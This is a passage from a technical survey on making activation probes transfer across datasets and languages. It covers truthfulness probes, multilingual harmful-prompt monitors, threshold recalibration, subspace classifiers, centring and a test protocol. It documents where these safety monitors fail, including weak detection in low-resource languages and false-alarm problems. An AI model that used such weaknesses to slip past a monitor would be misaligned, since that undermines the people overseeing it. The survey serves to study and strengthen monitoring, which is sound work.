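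Components chosen by their weight in a probe trained on the role-play data transferred about as badly as the full activations. Sparse feature probes, which also select features by their usefulness on the source data, have the same weakness. The experiment covers one model and one source dataset, and uses a layer taken from an earlier study of how well probes transfer between domains. Yoo and Skapars stopped at 100 components because later ones align less closely with SAE features. They did not train a probe on selected SAE features, so it is unclear whether these would be better candidates for the language model to choose from.

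## Choosing data, layers and thresholds so that a probe transfers

Yoo and Skapars improved transfer without collecting any new data. Most other remedies need new data, such as more labelled datasets, a few labelled examples from the target, or unlabelled text in the target language. Which of these a developer should collect depends on why the probe fails.

### Training on many datasets

A probe that follows a surface cue needs training data in which that cue varies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this with truthfulness probes on Llama-2-7B-chat, using the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream. One probe learned from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions. Other probes learned from 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. Average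 accuracy on eight datasets from three further kinds of task was:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test dataset's kind of task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

For logistic regression, broader training recovered about 15 of the 25 percentage points between the first and last rows. The broader probes also did slightly better than asking the model whether each answer was correct, which scored 64.8%.

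The variety of training datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each. Probes trained on only 10 examples per dataset did about as well as probes trained on 800. Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose the attention heads, so the saving in labels is smaller than the drop from 800 to 10.

An extension of the earlier two-dimensional example shows why the number of datasets matters. Suppose that K training datasets share a concept whose class means are 2 apart. Each dataset also has its own cue, in its own dimension, with class means 6 apart, and the noise has variance 1 in every dimension. Pooling the datasets leaves the concept's difference at 2 but reduces each cue's difference to 6/K. On a new dataset without any of these cues, the difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of

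Φ( 4 / √(8 + 72/K) )

| Training datasets | Weight of each cue relative to the concept | AUROC within a training dataset | AUROC on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | above 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

As before, logistic regression finds the same direction, and a comparison on familiar data would favour the worst probe.

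But adding more datasets does not reduce a probe's reliance on a cue that all of them share. The collection used by Liu and colleagues may contain such a cue, because GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, while the correct answers came from the original datasets. A probe could then gain accuracy on both the training and test datasets by recognising GPT-4's style.

Later evidence also favours varied training data, but less clearly. Kumar added styles and Schwarz used 43 categories of request, but both also made other changes to the probe, so the effect of the varied data is hard to separate. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues worked on all ten datasets, but it had been trained on all of them.

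### Resetting the threshold with a few target examples

If a probe ranks target examples well but its threshold no longer fits, a developer can keep the direction and move only the threshold. Aziz and colleagues tested this in their six low-resource languages:

1. Calculate the difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages, and keep it fixed.
2. Take *b* harmful and *b* harmless training prompts in the target language and score them along this direction.
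3. Choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on these prompts. If *b* is 0, use the high-resource training prompts instead.
4. Freeze the threshold and measure F1 on separate test prompts in the target language.

Aziz and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. A threshold set with one or two target-language examples per class often gave a better F1 than the high-resource threshold. They also used these examples to estimate a new direction in the target language. This direction improved as they added examples, but with few examples it usually did worse than the fixed direction.

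A threshold is a single number, whereas a direction has thousands of components, each with its own sampling error. Suppose that activations vary independently in 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the best direction separates the target classes by 4 standard deviations. A difference of means from *b* examples per class has sampling noise of variance 2/b in every dimension, so it separates the classes by roughly

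16 / √(16 + 200/b)

standard deviations. This is 1.1 for one example per class, 2.5 for 8 and 3.4 for 32. A high-resource direction that has a cosine of 0.7 with the best one separates the classes by 2.8 from the start, so the new direction needs about 12 examples per class to catch up. If the cosine is only 0.3, the new direction is already better with two examples per class. Such a low cosine is one possible explanation for the failure on hard negatives in Telugu, and if it is the right one, keeping the English direction would be a mistake.

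A threshold that maximises F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts allows too many false alarms for a monitor whose traffic is nearly all harmless. Setting a threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% requires only harmless examples, but many of them. Even a probe that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could plausibly have a false-positive rate of 1%.

Developers who already have traffic in the target language might be able to set a threshold without labelling it. If far fewer than 1% of requests are harmful, the 99th percentile of all scores is close to the threshold that would flag 1% of harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues did not test this method. Using a separate threshold for each language also requires the monitor to identify the language of each request, which is harder when a user mixes languages.

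### A subspace built from ten languages

One direction may be too few if languages express harm along partly different ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore also built a classifier that can use several:

1. Calculate a separate difference-of-means direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and scale each to length 1.
2. Stack these directions as the rows of a matrix and find its top *r* right-singular vectors. These are *r* perpendicular directions that together capture as much of the ten as possible.
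3. Project each activation onto these vectors, which gives *r* numbers, and standardise each number.
4. Train a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the projected high-resource prompts, adding *b* target prompts per class if they are available.
5. Choose a threshold, freeze it and test the classifier on new target prompts.

With *r* = 10, the subspace contains all ten directions, so the second step replaces them with perpendicular axes without discarding anything. The classifier learns ten weights instead of several thousand, which limits overfitting. The paper describes the fifth step inconsistently. Its text sets the threshold on the target examples, but its algorithm uses all the training examples, so one or two target prompts would have little effect on it.

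The extra directions improved F1 modestly. Averaged over the low-resource languages and all values of *b*, F1 rose from 0.866 with one dimension to 0.895 with ten for Gemma, from 0.781 to 0.815 for Qwen and from 0.680 to 0.720 for Llama. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.70. Llama's classifier was therefore barely useful on average.

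Aziz and colleagues then asked whether examples from one low-resource language help with another. They trained each classifier on the high-resource prompts and prompts from one low-resource language, then tested it on all six:

| Model | Mean F1, same language | Mean F1, other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

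For Gemma, the language of the extra examples hardly mattered. Scores on Swahili were 0.97 to 0.98 with nearly every choice, which suggests that the result depended more on the test language. For Llama, the average score on other languages was below the score from flagging every input, so a developer would need examples from each language. The languages that helped each other did not consistently share a script or family, though six languages are too few to find such a pattern.

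Two further tests used different harmful prompts. MultiJail contains unsafe prompts that native speakers translated from English, and IndoSafety contains the locally written and edited prompts described earlier. For Gemma, the best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933 on MultiJail, slightly higher than on IndoSafety. For Llama, the subspace classifier improved from 0.653 to 0.765 on MultiJail and from 0.560 to 0.713 on IndoSafety, apparently because it was calibrated with one example per class.

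For Qwen and Gemma, however, the single direction with a recalibrated threshold beat the subspace on these new prompts. The subspace's small advantage on the original dataset may therefore come partly from fitting that dataset more closely. Neither test included hard negatives. A subspace built from high-resource languages cannot contain a component of harm that exists only in the target language.

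### Subtracting each language's average

Centring removes a language's offset without any labels. The developer averages the activations of many texts in a language and subtracts the result from every activation in that language. If a share π of those texts is positive, the decomposition from earlier becomes

**x** − average = (y − π)(a_L**s** + **d**_L) + **ε**

Centring removes the offset **o**_L, so languages with different offsets can share a threshold. But the centred scores still depend on π. Suppose harmful and harmless scores are 3 standard deviations apart, and the developer centres a balanced dataset and sets the threshold at 0. The harmless scores then average −1.5, and the probe flags 7% of them. In traffic where only 1% of requests are harmful, the overall average is almost the same as the harmless average. After centring, the harmless scores average −0.03, and the same threshold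 flags 49% of them.

Developers can avoid this by calculating the averages from text with the same mix of content in every language, such as translations of the same documents. They could also use only harmless text in each language, including the language used to set the threshold.

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, measured the benefit of centring. Their probes detected questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", in eight languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% to 79% when they applied it to Khmer, even at the layer where probes transferred best overall. They then shifted the target language's activations so that their average matched the source language's. This substantially improved transfer across the layers, but the transferred probes were still less accurate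 than probes trained in the target language.

Centring shifts all of a language's activations by the same amount, so it cannot change how a linear probe ranks examples within that language. All of the improvement must therefore come from a better-placed threshold. Each question had a counterpart with the opposite kind of premise, which kept the classes balanced in every language, so the experiment did not test centring on unbalanced classes, where it fails.

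Xiao and colleagues nearly closed the remaining gap with a linear map. They found the matrix **W** that minimises

‖**X**_source − **X**_target**W**‖²

where each row of the two **X** matrices holds the activation of one question in the source or the target language. Unlike a shift, this map can change the ranking, which suggests that much of the remaining gap came from the direction. The cost is a set of translated questions and, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, a matrix of almost 17 million numbers for each pair of languages. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, an unrestricted linear map did worse than no correction, so this success may not extend to other settings.

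Centring can also remove other known offsets. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They subtracted the average activation for each token so that the probes could not use the difference between a full stop and a question mark.

### Choosing the layer and the penalty

A probe can be accurate in its training language at a given layer and still transfer poorly from that layer. Xiao and colleagues found that probes on Qwen2.5-7B transferred between languages worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. The gap between accuracy in the training language and accuracy in other languages was widest in the lowest layers.

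Choosing a layer by a probe's accuracy within one language can produce a probe that transfers to others. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) chose layers and token positions for negation probes this way, and the probes transferred well between most pairs of its four languages. Negation may be a favourable case, because probes in the middle layers detected it perfectly. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer and pooling rule varied with the behaviour and the data, so a choice that works for one concept may not suit another.

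A safer method is to treat each training dataset as the target in turn. For every layer and penalty strength, the developer trains a probe on all the other datasets and tests it on the one left out. The developer then picks the combination with the best average result, or the best result on its worst dataset, and uses those settings to train a final probe on all the datasets. With 10 datasets, 32 layers and 5 penalty strengths, the search requires 1,600 probes, but the model has to process each text only once.

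The L2 penalty changes the direction of the weight vector as well as its length. With balanced classes, a very strong penalty makes logistic regression approach the difference of means. Liu and colleagues found that, on unseen tasks in Mistral-7B, the difference of means was 77.1% accurate and logistic regression 72.2%. On the Llama model, logistic regression did much better once the test dataset was in the training data. Choosing the penalty by accuracy on familiar data would therefore tend to favour one that is too weak for transfer.

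Choosing settings by their results on the final target makes those results look better than they are. If 32 layers were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent error of 0.02, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.04 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real bias would be smaller. This also affects some of the best figures from Xiao and colleagues. Their 88.15% for Khmer in Qwen2.5-14B came from a Malay probe at layer 29, the best of many combinations of language and layer.

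### A test protocol

These results suggest the following order for testing a probe:

1. Set aside whole datasets and whole languages as targets before training anything.
2. Choose the layer, pooling rule and penalty by leaving out one source dataset at a time.
3. Include hard negatives in both the source and the target data.
4. Set the threshold on source data for a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%, and freeze it.
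5. For each target separately, report the recall and the actual false-positive rate at that threshold, along with the AUROC.
6. Train a text-only classifier on the same source data and test it on the same targets.
7. Train a second probe on part of each target dataset and test it on the rest.

The first step also means keeping translations of the training texts out of the test data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this with 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages. In each round, it trains on 200 problems in all the languages and tests on the other 50, so no problem appears in both sets, even in translation.

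The text-only classifier should be as strong as possible. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* checked its data with prompt length alone and concluded that a probe could not separate the XSTest prompts by length or imperative form. The near-chance result for length supports only the conclusion about length. A classifier trained on words and short phrases would also test for grammatical form and for vocabulary that differs between the classes.

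To control for random variation, Li and Kim also trained probes on shuffled labels. They counted a real probe as successful only if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of the shuffled-label probes, and by at least 5 percentage points. To choose that margin, they ran probes on the token just before each grammatical error, where there was nothing to detect. These probes scored between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above the shuffled-label probes. Li and Kim also found that similar sentence lengths and shared words had only a small effect on transfer between datasets.

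For an example of the last step, Li and Kim compared probes trained on English grammar with native probes, which were trained in the test language. In the two Llama models, the English probes succeeded on nearly as many datasets as the native probes. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, they succeeded on far fewer, even though the native probes showed that these models also encode grammaticality in the other languages.

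The source probe also has to work in its own language for a failed transfer to be informative. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes in 17 languages and tested transfer between all 272 ordered pairs. Accuracy fell as the syntactic distance between the two languages grew (correlation −0.66). But four of the 17 probes were no better than chance in their own language. Own-language accuracy also tended to be lower for languages that differed more from the rest (correlation −0.74), so part of the apparent effect of distance may come from weak source probes. A shortage of examples does not seem to explain the four failures, since Basque had the fewest (163) and its probe was still 75.5% accurate.
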